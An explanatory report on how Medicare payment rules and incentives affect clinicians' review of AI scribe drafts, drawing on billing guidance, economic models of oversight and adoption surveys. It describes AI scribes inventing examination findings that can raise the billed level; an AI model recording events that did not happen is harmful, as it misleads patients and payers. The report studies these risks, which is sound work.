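# How payment for human time and authorship weakens human review of AI work

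## How doctors are paid for time and for signed notes

Lawyers charge by the hour, consultants sell reports under their names, and American doctors earn much of their income from visits that they must write up and sign. Clients and insurers pay for a person's time or authorship and take it as a sign that someone competent did the work with care. Large language models now produce usable first drafts of these documents in seconds, leaving the professional to check the draft against what happened and correct it before signing. Payment usually depends on the hours or the signed document rather than on this review, and signing takes a moment whether or not the professional has read the draft. The question is whether such payment leads people to rubber-stamp AI work (approve it with little or no review) or to bill for time they didn't spend or complexity the work didn't have.

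Most of the evidence comes from American medicine. Many doctors there use an ambient AI scribe, software that records a medical visit and drafts the clinical note for the clinician to review and sign. Each visit produces a note, a computer log and a bill, which researchers can compare. Understanding that evidence requires knowing how a note leads to payment. The rules below are mainly those of Medicare, the federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, and private insurers use many of the same rules.

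### From conversation to bill

Suppose a woman with diabetes and high blood pressure sees her family doctor for a follow-up. They talk, and the doctor examines her, changes one drug, orders a blood test and writes a note. According to CMS's *Evaluation and Management Services* (2026), a booklet on billing for visits, the note should cover the reason for the visit, the relevant history and findings, the diagnosis and the plan. The doctor signs the note, and the practice sends Medicare a claim. Under fee-for-service, which pays for each visit or procedure, the claim carries a code for the visit's level, from 1 to 5, which sets the fee.

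The doctor can justify the level by the difficulty of the medical decisions or by the total time the clinician personally spent on the day of the visit, according to *Physician Fee Schedule Payment for Office and Outpatient Evaluation and Management Visits*, guidance from Palmetto GBA, a company that processes Medicare claims. For a returning patient, level 3 requires 20 minutes, level 4 requires 30 and level 5 requires 40. CMS requires the full time, with no rounding up from the halfway point, and the clinician must record the minutes. Not all of that time has to be face to face. For hospital visits that a physician shares with, say, a nurse practitioner, CMS counts reading test results beforehand and writing up the record afterwards. The American Medical Association (AMA), which defines the codes, counts the same activities for office visits.

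Difficulty depends on how many problems the doctor dealt with and how serious they were, how much information she had to weigh, and how risky the treatment decisions were. Two of these must reach the level billed. The AMA's *Are physicians required to redocument non-physician entries in the patient record?* gives the example of an asthma flare-up billed at level 4, for which the doctor needs a record of the breathing symptoms, the raised breathing rate and what she heard through the stethoscope. That record is only supporting evidence, since history and examination no longer set the level. They did under the rules of 1995 and 1997, when reviewers counted the items in the note, according to Noridian's *Evaluation and Management (E/M)*. Reviewers stopped counting in 2021, and CMS now tells clinicians not to choose a level by the volume of documentation. A longer note doesn't raise the payment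 by itself, but the record must still support the level, so a drafting tool can change the bill by including relevant details. If the note mentions one more condition the doctor managed, or an old result she compared with the new one, a visit that would have passed only as level 3 can qualify as level 4.

Medicare converts the level into dollars through relative value units (RVUs). Each service has RVUs for the clinician's work, the costs of running the practice and malpractice insurance. A visit with a returning patient carries 1.30 work RVUs at level 3, 1.92 at level 4 and 2.80 at level 5. Medicare multiplies the RVUs by a conversion factor, which for most clinicians in 2026 is $33.40, according to McDermott+'s *CY 2026 Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Takeaways*. The work part of the fee is therefore about $43 at level 3 and $94 at level 5, before adjustment for local costs. RVUs for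 practice costs also rise with the level, which widens the gap. A single visit is more likely to shift by one level than by two, but the differences add up over many visits. A doctor who bills four visits a day at level 5 instead of level 3, over 200 working days, collects roughly $40,000 more for the 1,200 extra work RVUs.

Many doctors work for a hospital or medical group, which collects the Medicare fee. The visit level can still affect their pay, because many of their bonuses depend on work RVUs. If a contract paid $50 per work RVU, for example, a doctor would earn $65 for a level 3 visit and $140 for a level 5 visit.

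Medicare's rates are also about to fall. *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* (Blake, 2026) reports a conversion factor of $32.63 for 2027. Most of the drop comes from the end of a temporary 2.5% raise that Congress passed for 2026 (KFF, *Medicare Physician Payments*, 2026). A practice whose costs stay the same can make up the loss by seeing patients for more visits, billing visits at higher levels or getting more money from other payers.

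Medicare sometimes cuts payment for work that has become quicker or that it already pays for elsewhere. From 2027, CMS will take 20% off the cheaper service when an office visit and a minor procedure fall on the same day. In 2026 it began applying a 2.5% "efficiency adjustment" to most procedures, but the final rule exempts time-based codes, including office visits, according to *2026 Physician Fee Schedule Finalized* from CAPC, a palliative care organisation. So a visit billed by difficulty keeps all its points even if a scribe saves the doctor several minutes.

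When a doctor bills by time, the minutes she spends checking a draft note can affect her pay. If a 42-minute visit used to include eight minutes of writing the note, and she now spends two minutes checking a draft instead, she can honestly bill only 36 minutes, which is level 4. If she spent eight minutes checking the draft, she could count all eight, because correcting a note is also documentation. Difficulty-based billing pays her the same whether she checks the draft for eight minutes, two minutes or not at all.

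### Hospital stays and risk scores

Visit levels are one way that notes affect payment. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) compares how AI scribes interact with different forms of payment, including two others that matter here.

Medicare pays a hospital for each discharge according to the patient's diagnosis-related group. Staff called coders translate the chart into diagnosis and procedure codes, which place the stay in a group with a fixed weight. Simple pneumonia, for example, has three groups, depending on whether the chart records a major complication, a lesser one or none. If the doctor's note mentions that the patient was also in acute respiratory failure, the hospital receives more for the same bed and antibiotics. Dai and colleagues point out that more detailed documentation can move discharges into higher-paying groups. The doctor bills separately for her hospital visits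 and receives no direct share of the extra payment.

The other payment route is Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare. The government pays an insurance plan by capitation, a fixed payment per member for a period, whatever services the member uses. Because a flat sum would reward plans for enrolling healthy people, CMS applies risk adjustment and pays more for members with more serious recorded diagnoses. It computes each member's risk score from the diagnosis codes that clinicians submit, according to ASPE's *Transcript-Cited GenAI Payment Model for Care Coordination Environmental Scan* (2026), a background paper for a federal advisory committee. If a patient comes in about a sore knee and the doctor also assesses and records his chronic kidney disease, the plan's payment for him can rise even though the fee for the visit stays the same.

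One note can affect both kinds of payment, since a Medicare Advantage plan may pay its doctors by visit level while the government pays the plan by diagnosis. Dai and colleagues stress that the doctor gains from the diagnoses only if her contract gives her a share of the plan's revenue. CMS already reduces payments to plans to offset their heavier recording of diagnoses. The reductions also affect plans and practices that recorded no more than before, and Dai and colleagues expect clinics that adopt scribes late to miss the early gains and then be paid at the lowered rates.

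### Services that Medicare pays for by the minute

For some services, the fee doesn't depend on how difficult the decisions are. Psychotherapists bill by the length of the session. In remote monitoring, clinic staff follow readings from a connected device that the patient uses at home, such as a blood pressure cuff, and part of the payment depends on how many minutes they spend on this each month.

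The CMS booklet shows how strict the thresholds can be. A doctor treating a critically ill patient may bill the main critical care code only after 30 minutes in a day. The next unit begins at 104 minutes, and she may not treat anyone else during the time she counts. Monthly chronic pain management requires 30 minutes in person with the physician or another qualified professional, and further time is billed in 15-minute blocks. In teaching hospitals, a supervising doctor who bills a timed procedure must be present for the whole period claimed, so time the trainee spends alone does not count.

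Payment for these services is for time, and the note is the main evidence that the time was spent. A program that writes a full session note in seconds makes that evidence easy to produce without changing the time spent. Remote monitoring looks the most vulnerable, because no patient is in the room to notice whether anyone is paying attention. In November 2026 CMS settled on restrictions for the outside companies that handle this monitoring for clinics, but it delayed the date they take effect (Landi, 2026, *CMS finalizes steeper Medicare physician pay cuts for 2027*).

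### What a signature certifies

CMS's fact sheet *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024) defines a handwritten signature as a mark "signifying knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation". Doctors have long employed human scribes to type notes during visits, and the rules for scribes are the nearest precedent for software that does the same work. The scribe does not have to sign or date anything. Under CMS's *Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements* (2024), a revision of the manual that its claims reviewers follow, the treating clinician who signs "affirms the note adequately documents the care provided". The fact sheet does not require the clinician to record who transcribed the entry.

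CMS updated that fact sheet in July 2025. LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements* summarises the change as requiring clinicians to sign records transcribed by another party, including artificial intelligence or dictation software. *Medicare Medical Records*, from CSSC Operations, another Medicare contractor, adds that the signature confirms the provider's certification that the service was reasonable and medically necessary.

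Medicare lets a doctor sign a note that another person or a machine wrote, but it is less clear how much reading it expects first. For a medical student's entry, CMS tells the doctor to "review and verify" it. For a rubber stamp, which CMS permits only to signers with a physical disability, stamping certifies a review of the document under the manual. For an ordinary signature on a scribe's note, the manual mentions only the affirmation that the note is adequate. A doctor could hardly affirm that honestly without reading the note. But the manual sets no reading time and calls for neither a comparison with a recording nor a record of edits, so a claims reviewer cannot tell from a signature whether the doctor read the note.

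Letting doctors adopt another person's draft does not necessarily discourage them from reading it. The AMA reports that senior doctors at Stanford Children's Health reviewed 4% of medical students' notes before the hospital let them rely on those notes and 84% afterwards. Before the change, students' notes had no use in billing, so busy doctors had little reason to open them. The figures don't measure how closely the doctors read.

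### What an ambient AI scribe does

UTHealth Houston's *Introducing*, a compliance page from a Texas medical school, describes the usual sequence. The clinician tells the patient about the recording and gets consent. A microphone then records the whole conversation, including small talk. Speech recognition transcribes it, and a language model sorts the transcript into the parts of a clinical note: the patient's account of the illness, a review of symptoms by body system, the examination, and the reasoning behind the diagnosis and treatment. ASPE adds that some newer tools also fill in orders, diagnosis codes and billing codes.

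Clinicians are supposed to check the draft note before signing it. UTHealth Houston asks them to read the entire note, correct it, remove anything the software made up and make sure the record supports the medical need for the service. The clinician then attests to the note, and the record system locks it and logs changes. Coders work from the finished note, sometimes with software that suggests codes. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes newer tools that may assign codes on their own. An error the clinician misses can therefore easily end up in the claim.

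AI-drafted notes can leave out things that doctors notice but do not say aloud, sometimes on purpose because the patient is listening. ASPE warns that a recording will miss these observations. Drafts can also add things that were never said or done. UTHealth Houston gives the invented example of a patient who remarks that the kids have been exhausting lately, and a draft that reports fatigue and increased stress at home. UTHealth Houston's *Trust, But Verify!* describes an invented routine follow-up in which the software records a normal heart examination, with no swelling in the legs, although the doctor had not examined the heart. A tired reader could easily miss this error because the sentence is plausible and medically unremarkable. The false entry could also help to justify billing the visit at a higher level than it warranted.

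The clinician is best placed to catch such a sentence because they were in the room. Later checks are harder because some tools do not store the recording or transcript. GAO notes that this limits independent assessment of the tools' accuracy. Insurers see even less. UTHealth Houston describes the AI scribe as "invisible to the payers", who care whether the documentation matches the visit.

### Three different misstatements

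A clinician who signs a note and sends a claim asserts several things, any of which can be false while the others are true.

A doctor's claim may include time she did not spend. If she bills a visit at level 5 by time, she is stating that she spent at least 40 minutes on it. If software did the work of six of those minutes and she bills for them anyway, the claim is false, even if the note is accurate.

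A doctor's signature may appear on a note that the doctor neither wrote nor adopted. A doctor adopts a draft from a scribe, a student or a program by accepting it as their own account and taking responsibility for it. If an assistant clicks the signature button under the doctor's login, or the record system completes drafts automatically, no clinician has adopted the note, even if every word in it is accurate.

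A clinician may also declare a review that she did not do. In UTHealth Houston's sample attestation, she states that she has "reviewed and verified that this documentation accurately reflects the encounter". A doctor who signs thirty unread drafts at the end of the day has adopted them and may be quite willing to answer for them, but her statement that she reviewed them is untrue. UTHealth Houston's *Ambient Documentation* describes a case in which a provider signs several notes without review, and some of them contain physical examinations that never happened.

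Schedules and computer logs can expose time not spent, and login records can show who signed. Evidence of review is weaker, because a doctor may read an accurate draft closely and change nothing. Misstating time, signature or review is also different from upcoding, which means billing a higher level or more diagnoses than the care supports. A doctor may sign an unread note that supports exactly the right level, or read every line and leave in a diagnosis she knows is inflated. Whether a misstatement also breaks the False Claims Act, the US law that penalises knowingly false claims for government money, depends on what the signer knew and whether the misstatement mattered to payment.

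### When the higher bill is the correct one

Billed levels often rise after clinics adopt AI scribes, and the higher bills may be correct. Before the scribe, many doctors under-coded, meaning they billed for less than the care supported, often because their notes were incomplete. Dai and colleagues describe busy clinicians omitting long-standing conditions, understating how hard a decision was, or skipping details that coding rules require. The researchers think higher work RVUs and longer lists of diagnoses often come from correcting these omissions, but they don't estimate how often.

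In the diabetes visit, the doctor weighed the kidney results before changing the blood pressure drug. She might once have written only two lines and billed level 3, but with those facts in the note, the visit supports level 4. Medicare pays about $21 more for level 4, and its rules already allowed that payment for the work she did. The practice has a legitimate reason to want this correction, because scribes cost money. ASPE cites an American Academy of Family Physicians estimate of $150 to $200 a month, which ten such visits would cover.

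A draft that listed the kidney results as reviewed when the doctor had never opened them could lead to the same level 4 claim and, if Medicare asked for the record, an equally convincing note. Telling this note from an accurate one requires comparing it with the visit. Where the software has deleted the recording, the last good opportunity to do that was the doctor's own check before she signed.

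## Why saved time may not go into checking: the economic theory

An AI scribe that drafts a note in seconds frees some of the time a doctor used to spend writing. She could use that time to compare the draft with what she remembers, or she could see another patient, answer messages or go home on time. Any rule that relies on her signature depends on her spending enough of that time reading the draft. Economists have modelled this kind of choice for decades, and in most of their models people spend the time on something else unless they have enough incentive to check.

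### Pay for one task out of two

The oldest of these arguments comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which studies workers who divide their attention among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or good writing, so a teacher who responds to the bonus spends less time on what the tests miss.

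Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest result concerns a homeowner who hires a builder. She can measure whether he finishes on time but not how much care he takes, and the job is worth nothing to her if he takes none. They assume that the builder minds only how much attention he gives in total, not how he splits it, and that he will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. On a flat fee, he loses nothing by dividing his attention as she asks. If she adds even a small bonus for punctuality, each hour he spends on care costs him part of the bonus, so he stops taking care altogether. She does better to pay the flat fee, even though she can measure punctuality.

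In a clinic, the signed visit is the counterpart of punctuality. Doctors earn work RVUs, and the bonuses tied to them, for the visit whether or not anyone read the note. Without the software, a doctor had to give the content some attention to produce a note she could sign, although templates and copied text had already reduced how much. An AI draft reduces it much further. More generally, the 2026 paper *Toward a Bad Job Economy* models AI as cutting the cost of satisfactory work far more than the cost of excellent work, which makes high effort more expensive for an employer to obtain. A doctor can now produce a passable note with a click, but she still has to spend time reading it to make sure it is accurate.

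Attention to the unpaid task falls to zero only because the builder doesn't care how he splits his time. Few doctors are like that. One who dislikes signing a wrong note might give up some reading for money, but probably not all of it. The paid and unpaid tasks can also help each other, and Holmstrom and Milgrom show that paying for only one of them then does less harm and may do some good. A family doctor who sees the same patients for years has this kind of reason to read the note, because an accurate note today shortens the next visit, while an emergency doctor who will never see the patient again lacks that reason.

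If the argument holds, doctors paid by work RVU should use more of the saved time for extra visits than salaried doctors with the same software, and should spend less time reading each note. Equal reading time in the two groups would be strong evidence against the argument. However, doctors who like a fast pace may choose contracts that reward it, so a difference between the groups might not be caused by how they are paid. A better test would be to study a clinic that changes its contracts while keeping its staff and software.

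### Billing by the hour

An hourly rate pays the same for a minute of reading as for a minute of anything else, so it seems to solve the problem. Suppose a consultant charges $300 an hour for a task that used to take 60 minutes, and AI cuts it to 20. Her honest bill falls from $300 to $100. If she has enough clients, she can do three such tasks an hour and earn as much as before. Otherwise, she must accept the lower income or bill 60 minutes for 20 minutes' work.

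She could also spend 25 minutes checking the draft, bill 45 minutes and collect $225. The client would then be paying directly for real review, which never happens under per-visit payment. But the client cannot tell whether she checked the draft, because the invoice would look the same if she billed those 25 minutes without doing so. Skipping the check would save her time.

Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026), in *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*, explain why paying by the hour once worked reasonably well. Clients couldn't see how hard a consultant was thinking, but they could count people and days, which roughly tracked effort. When the firm uses AI internally, the same report may take a team of analysts several weeks or one consultant several hours, and the client sees only the report. A standard result in contract theory is that payment should depend on each measure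 in proportion to how closely it tracks effort. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos conclude that clients should rely less on hours and more on fixed fees or results. However, payment by results works only where the client can trace the result to the consultant's work. A doctor, for example, would struggle to link a patient's recovery to one carefully corrected note.

Medicare's time thresholds strengthen the temptation to record false minutes, because a few minutes can change the fee. The doctor in the earlier example, whose 42-minute visit now takes 36 minutes, would lose about $29 in the work part of the fee by billing level 4 instead of level 5. She could keep that money by recording four minutes that didn't happen. If time-based pay does encourage false minutes, recorded minutes should stay the same after the software arrives while the minutes in computer logs fall. The gap should be widest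 among professionals short of clients and in visits that would otherwise fall just below a threshold. If recorded and logged minutes fall together, the professionals are billing honestly. A small gap would prove little, because logs miss work away from the screen.

### Better drafts and less effort

People can put in less effort even when their pay doesn't depend on volume. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, modelled an organisation that wants to choose the best of several projects. An AI system identifies the best one with some probability and without effort, and a person can also identify it by working at it. The more often the AI succeeds, the less often the person's work makes a difference, so the person does less of it. The economists describe the danger as a temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

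In the simplest version of the model, effort runs from 0 to 1. If the AI has the final say and its success rate rises from 50% to 90%, the person's effort falls from 0.5 to 0.1. People who keep the final say, as a doctor does when she signs, work harder, especially when the AI's choice suits them less. If the AI's choice is worth half as much to the person as their own favourite, the same improvement lowers effort only from 0.75 to 0.55. If the two are worth the same, effort falls from 0.5 to 0.1, just as it does when the AI has the final say.

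In clinical notes, a draft that supports a higher visit level benefits the doctor who signs it, so she has less reason to scrutinize the sentence that raises the level. If doctors behave like the people in the model, they should restore omitted work more reliably than they delete examinations that never happened. Researchers could test this by comparing recordings of visits with the drafts and signed notes.

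The organisation can end up worse off too. When the person and the organisation want exactly the same thing, an AI that succeeds half the time leaves the organisation with three quarters of the value it got from the person alone, because the person halves their effort. A manager might then sensibly choose a weaker tool, or none. Athey and colleagues show that better AI always benefits the organisation if people's effort responds only weakly to it, or if their interests were already so far from the organisation's that their effort was worth little. Their basic model is more favourable than real life in one respect, because its AI either finds the answer or offers nothing, so the person knows when to step in. An AI scribe always produces a draft, and the wrong sentences look like the right ones.

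Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who study business operations at the Wharton School, call a related problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as errors become rare. Bastani and Cachon favour tools with predictable weaknesses, because people then know where to check. For example, a doctor who knows that her software tends to invent normal examination findings can read those findings closely and skim the rest.

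Under this theory, the same doctor should read less after an update that improves the drafts and more after one that worsens them, whatever her contract. Edit rates alone aren't enough to test this, because a better draft needs fewer corrections even when the doctor reads every word.

### When is a draft worth reading?

A calculation with invented numbers brings these arguments together. A doctor needs 2 minutes to read a draft, and her time is worth $3 a minute, so reading costs her $6. A serious error that gets into the record costs her, on average, $200 in trouble. Reading is worth her time when more than 3% of drafts contain such an error, because 3% of $200 is $6.

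Now suppose that 6% of drafts contain a serious error. Skipping the reading would cost her $12 a note on average, so she reads. If she catches every serious error, none reach the record. The vendor then improves the software until only 1% of drafts contain a serious error. Skipping now costs her $2 a note on average and saves her $6, so she stops reading. Out of 1,000 notes, 10 now enter the record with a serious error, so the record is less accurate even though the software has improved.

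That outcome depends heavily on the assumption that she catches every error. If she had caught 70% of the errors in the old drafts, 18 per 1,000 would have slipped through, and the 10 that now slip through unread would be an improvement. With these error rates, the record gets worse only if she used to catch more than five errors in six.

The $200 is only the doctor's share of the loss from an error. If the full cost, including harm to the patient and overpayment by the insurer, is $1,000, reading is worth its $6 whenever more than 0.6% of drafts contain a serious error. Between 0.6% and 3%, she rationally skips the reading even though it would be worth doing when everyone's losses are counted. If the full cost is $500, skipping it at a 1% error rate is better overall.

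Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) develop a more general version in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. Their worker chooses whether to do a task by hand or give it to AI, and how much effort to put into checking the result. The benefit of checking is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance of noticing, times what a correction is worth after subtracting the effort of redoing the work. In the model, a tiny difference in ability can move a worker from doing the whole task by hand to accepting the AI's output unchecked. Workers know exactly how good the AI is, and they switch because the effort they save is worth more to them than the successes they give up. The institution can still end up worse off, because it loses more from a mistake than the worker does.

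The effort needed to check AI work also varies by job. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, argues that a reviewer of AI analysis must already know the right analysis or work it out again, so the promised savings arrive only to the extent that oversight relaxes. Clinical notes are easier to check because the doctor was in the room and can compare the draft with her memory. That memory fades, so she will probably catch more errors in two minutes of reading straight after the visit than in two minutes in the evening, when she has twenty other patients to keep apart.

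Stopping review can also be the productive choice. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who earns a reward for each successful project and divides a fixed number of hours between reviewing AI output and taking on more projects. The worker earns the most by stopping review well before the AI is perfect. For example, if a review that catches about 63% of the errors takes one hour and the fixed work on each project takes ten, the worker should stop reviewing once the AI fails on fewer than one project in eleven. Total successful output still rises as the AI improves, because the worker spends the saved time on more projects.

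That good result requires workers to judge the AI correctly. If they overrate it, they withdraw effort too early, and a better AI can lead to fewer successful projects. Qi and Wang doubt that experience corrects this mistake, since tools change every few months and perform differently from task to task. A doctor who has stopped reading drafts also no longer sees the errors that would change her mind. Her pay gives her less reason to read than the worker in the model has, because that worker earns nothing for a failed project, while a doctor paid fee-for-service collects the same fee for a visit with a flawed note unless someone notices the flaw.

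A hospital could try to get reviewers to read the notes again by paying for accuracy, but Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under any payment based only on accuracy, the amount needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. Under the paper's simplest assumptions, keeping a reviewer's effort steady while the error rate falls from 6% to 1% takes six times the reward per correct item. Most of that money would pay for items the AI got right by itself. They propose planting deliberate errors and paying reviewers for catching those, so that the reward for attention no longer depends on how often the AI makes mistakes.

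### What people did when the pay changed

Real people may not calculate the way these models assume. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with 180 online participants, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they could accept the software's label or classify it themselves. Because classifying takes effort, a rational person should accept the software's label even when it is somewhat less likely to be right than their own. The acceptable gap depends on the effort divided by the stakes. If the effort is worth 10 cents and a right answer is worth $1 more than a wrong one, the person should tolerate software that is up to 10 percentage points less accurate.

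One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer, however they reached it, and accepted the software's label 50.5% of the time. A second group earned 3 pence for a correct answer and 3 more for solving it themselves, and accepted the label 13.0% of the time. A third group earned a larger bonus of 6 pence for solving it themselves, but only where the software had low confidence, and accepted the label 19.9% of the time. Pay clearly changed how often people accepted the label, but accuracy differed much less, at 64.3% in the first group, 63.2% in the second and 65.3% in the third.

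Some people also gamed the bonus by choosing to solve the photograph themselves and then giving the answer the software had already shown them. The rate of such matching answers was 45% with the flat bonus and 17% without one. Some of those people must have honestly agreed with the software, but several participants admitted doing it for the money. A hospital that paid doctors to declare a review might get a similar result. The comparison is limited, however, because the participants were solving photographs for pennies, without a physician's salary, licence or patients.

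To illustrate how to fit their model to data, Huang and colleagues used one of 33 clinicians who read medical images with and without AI help. Alone, the clinician got every finding right in 44.7% of 38 cases and took about 173 seconds per case. The software alone got every finding right in 36.8% of cases. With the software's help, the clinician did so in 39.5% and took about 117 seconds per case. In the model's terms, the clinician caught only about 9% of the software's errors. One clinician's results can't show what is typical, but they fit the theory's prediction that AI help saves time and leaves most of the errors in place.

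### Norms, lawsuits and patients

The calculation above left out professional norms, which push towards reading. Suppose the doctor feels bad about signing an unread note and would pay $5 to avoid the feeling. At a 1% error rate, reading now saves her $2 in expected trouble and $5 in discomfort, which is more than the $6 it costs, so she reads. She feels this discomfort with every unread note, so unlike the expected trouble from errors, it doesn't shrink as the software improves. A norm may therefore be the strongest protection against skipped reading when a tool is very accurate. But when the waiting room is full, her time may be worth $5 a minute, and then reading costs $10 and she skips it.

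According to Wharton's summary, norms alone aren't enough to sustain attention when AI rarely fails. Norms could matter more in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where people do some unpaid work willingly. But a norm of reading could weaken if doctors come to trust the software and no longer feel uncomfortable signing notes they haven't read. If norms determine how doctors check, we would expect them to read routine and risky notes alike, and to keep reading as the software improves. If doctors instead weigh the effort against the benefit, we would expect them to read more closely when the stakes are high or a cancelled appointment leaves them time.

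The $200 already includes the risk of a lawsuit. If an error comes to light once in fifty times and then costs the doctor $10,000, its average cost is $200. If it came to light only once in a hundred times, the average would be $100, and reading would be worthwhile only if more than 6% of drafts had a serious error. The chance of proving an error therefore matters as much as the size of the award. Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance firm, makes a similar point in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* about contracts in which a provider of AI-assisted work promises to pay if it goes wrong. If the client can prove a failure only half the time, the promised payment must be twice the loss to cover it on average, and the promise is worth only as much as the provider can afford and the courts will enforce.

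Errors in an AI scribe's notes are often hard to prove. If the software has deleted the recording, a patient who says that nobody listened to her heart has only her word against a signed note. Malpractice insurance covers some of the doctor's remaining loss. But people don't always weigh rare disasters by their odds, and one colleague's lawsuit may keep a whole department checking its notes for years. Penalties for false claims also add to the expected loss, by an amount that depends on the chance of an audit.

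Patients were also in the room, and American patients can usually read their notes online. They can't easily judge whether a record supports level 4, but they know whether the doctor examined them. A complaint may take up only ten minutes of the doctor's time, which is too little to change the calculation much. Complaints may matter more for what they tell her. If a doctor has stopped reading her notes and three patients tell her in a month that theirs are wrong, she learns that her software is making errors she would have missed by signing the notes unread.

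A doctor may also see less need to read a draft note if the patient will read it, because the patient may catch an error before anyone acts on it. Record systems log when a patient opens a note, so researchers could study which effect is larger by looking at whether doctors spend longer on drafts for patients who have opened earlier notes.

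## Surveys of who uses AI scribes and what buyers want from them

A clinic's reason for buying an AI scribe can affect how its doctors use the time the software saves. A doctor whose employer wants her to finish work earlier has more time to read drafts than one whose employer wants extra visits. Several surveys have asked doctors and executives what they want from the software. Others have estimated how many people use it, and their estimates vary widely.

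### How many clinicians use a scribe

GAO, a US government agency, reported in July 2026 that the share of clinicians using AI to help with documentation or coding had risen from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026. It took these figures from the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran from 15 January to 2 February and drew 1,692 doctors. The AMA listed 17 uses of AI and asked which ones doctors "currently incorporate into your practice". Of the 1,342 who answered, 28% chose an option covering billing codes, medical charts and visit notes, which also includes software that only suggests codes. Another option, which included progress notes, drew 30%, so a doctor with a scribe could have chosen either or both. The 2024 and 2026 figures are also not strictly comparable, because the AMA has since added uses to the list and begun counting partly completed questionnaires.

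Doximity, an online network for doctors, asked specifically about voice-based tools such as ambient listening and AI scribes. Use rose from 20% of respondents in March and April 2025 to 29% between November 2025 and January 2026. Doximity surveyed 3,151 of its members in 15 specialties, leaving out emergency medicine and most kinds of surgery, and it warns that the results may not hold for the whole profession. Still, two surveys with different samples and questions both suggest that use was a little under 30% at the start of 2026.

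Use has probably grown since then. *Primary Care Doctors Daily AI Usage Hits 75 Percent* (Yesil, 2026) describes a survey by Elation Health, which sells medical-record software. Daily use of AI among primary care clinicians rose from 45% in mid-2025 to 75% in late 2026. That figure covers AI tools of every kind, so it is only weak evidence about scribe use.

Figures for hospitals are much higher. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that 62.6% of the 2,784 hospitals using Epic, the largest American record system, had adopted an ambient tool by June 2025. The researchers counted every hospital in the health systems that Epic named as having installed such a tool or being in the process of installing one, so a system trying the software in a few clinics would have added all its hospitals to the total. The 1,744 adopters make up about 27% of all American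 hospitals, and the researchers did not look for adopters on other record systems. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* reports a similar figure from a survey of executives from 120 health systems, 68% of which used AI for clinical note-taking.

An organisation counts as a user in these surveys even if most of its clinicians don't use the software. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) describes an academic health system that offered a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians in January 2025. By the end of March, clinicians had used it for 20.1% of visit notes. The Peterson Health Technology Institute, a nonprofit that evaluates health technology, convened a taskforce of health system executives, software vendors and investors. The institute's report, *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare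 Delivery Systems* (2025), found that where health systems offered a scribe widely, 20% to 50% of clinicians typically took it up. One organisation said its active users turned it on for 30% to 40% of visits. If a third of clinicians used a scribe for a third of their visits, it would draft one note in nine.

How a survey recruits respondents matters too, as two surveys of British general practitioners (GPs) suggest. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) found that 14% of 1,003 GPs were using ambient scribes in August 2025, while *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of 598 GPs were using AI scribes. GPs under 40 made up 57% of the second sample, compared with 41% of GPs in England, but weighting the answers raised the estimate to 43%, so age probably doesn't explain the gap. Use may have grown between the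 surveys, and a questionnaire about AI scribes may attract people who have tried one. The first survey should have had less of that problem because its questions were part of a medical website's regular monthly survey.

### Relief from paperwork, then revenue

Many doctors want a scribe because notes take up their evenings. *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (Patel, Richwine and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of more than 8,000 American family doctors. About four in ten said they spent three or four hours a day documenting care outside office hours, and nearly as many said one or two hours. Doctors must complete the survey to maintain their board certification, so the results don't depend on who chose to answer.

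When Doximity asked doctors how they would use time saved by AI, allowing several answers, 75% chose personal time and 72% their own wellness. Only 37% wanted more time with their current patients, and 19% wanted to take on new ones. These preferences don't match the prediction that doctors paid by volume will turn saved time into visits, but they are weak evidence of what doctors will do. Among Doximity members already using AI, 49% said it had given them more capacity for new patients.

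Employers told the Peterson taskforce that their main aim, too, was to reduce burnout. One executive said the doctors "were immensely happy and that was enough of a strategy early on". Health systems also hoped to increase revenue through more visits or fuller documentation, but most said increasing visits was not a priority. Some feared that even reporting visit numbers would put clinicians off the tool.

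The pattern of hospital adoption partly supports this account. After adjusting for other differences, *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals* found that 73% of the Epic hospitals with the heaviest workloads for their staffing had adopted a tool, compared with 62% of those with the lightest. The rate was 70% among nonprofit hospitals and 29% among for-profit ones, which might have been expected to adopt first if revenue were the main attraction. However, hospitals with stronger finances also adopted more, so the ability to pay mattered as well as the need for relief.

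By 2026, executives wanted a financial return from AI scribes. For *Everyone agrees AI scribes are increasing health care costs*, Trang (2026) interviewed Mac Boyter of KLAS, a health care research firm. Boyter hears from finance and technology chiefs that their clinicians love the tools, "But I need to see the money." One chief medical information officer told him in 2023 that scribes were "magic", but she now wants "coding uplift", meaning higher payment for visits.

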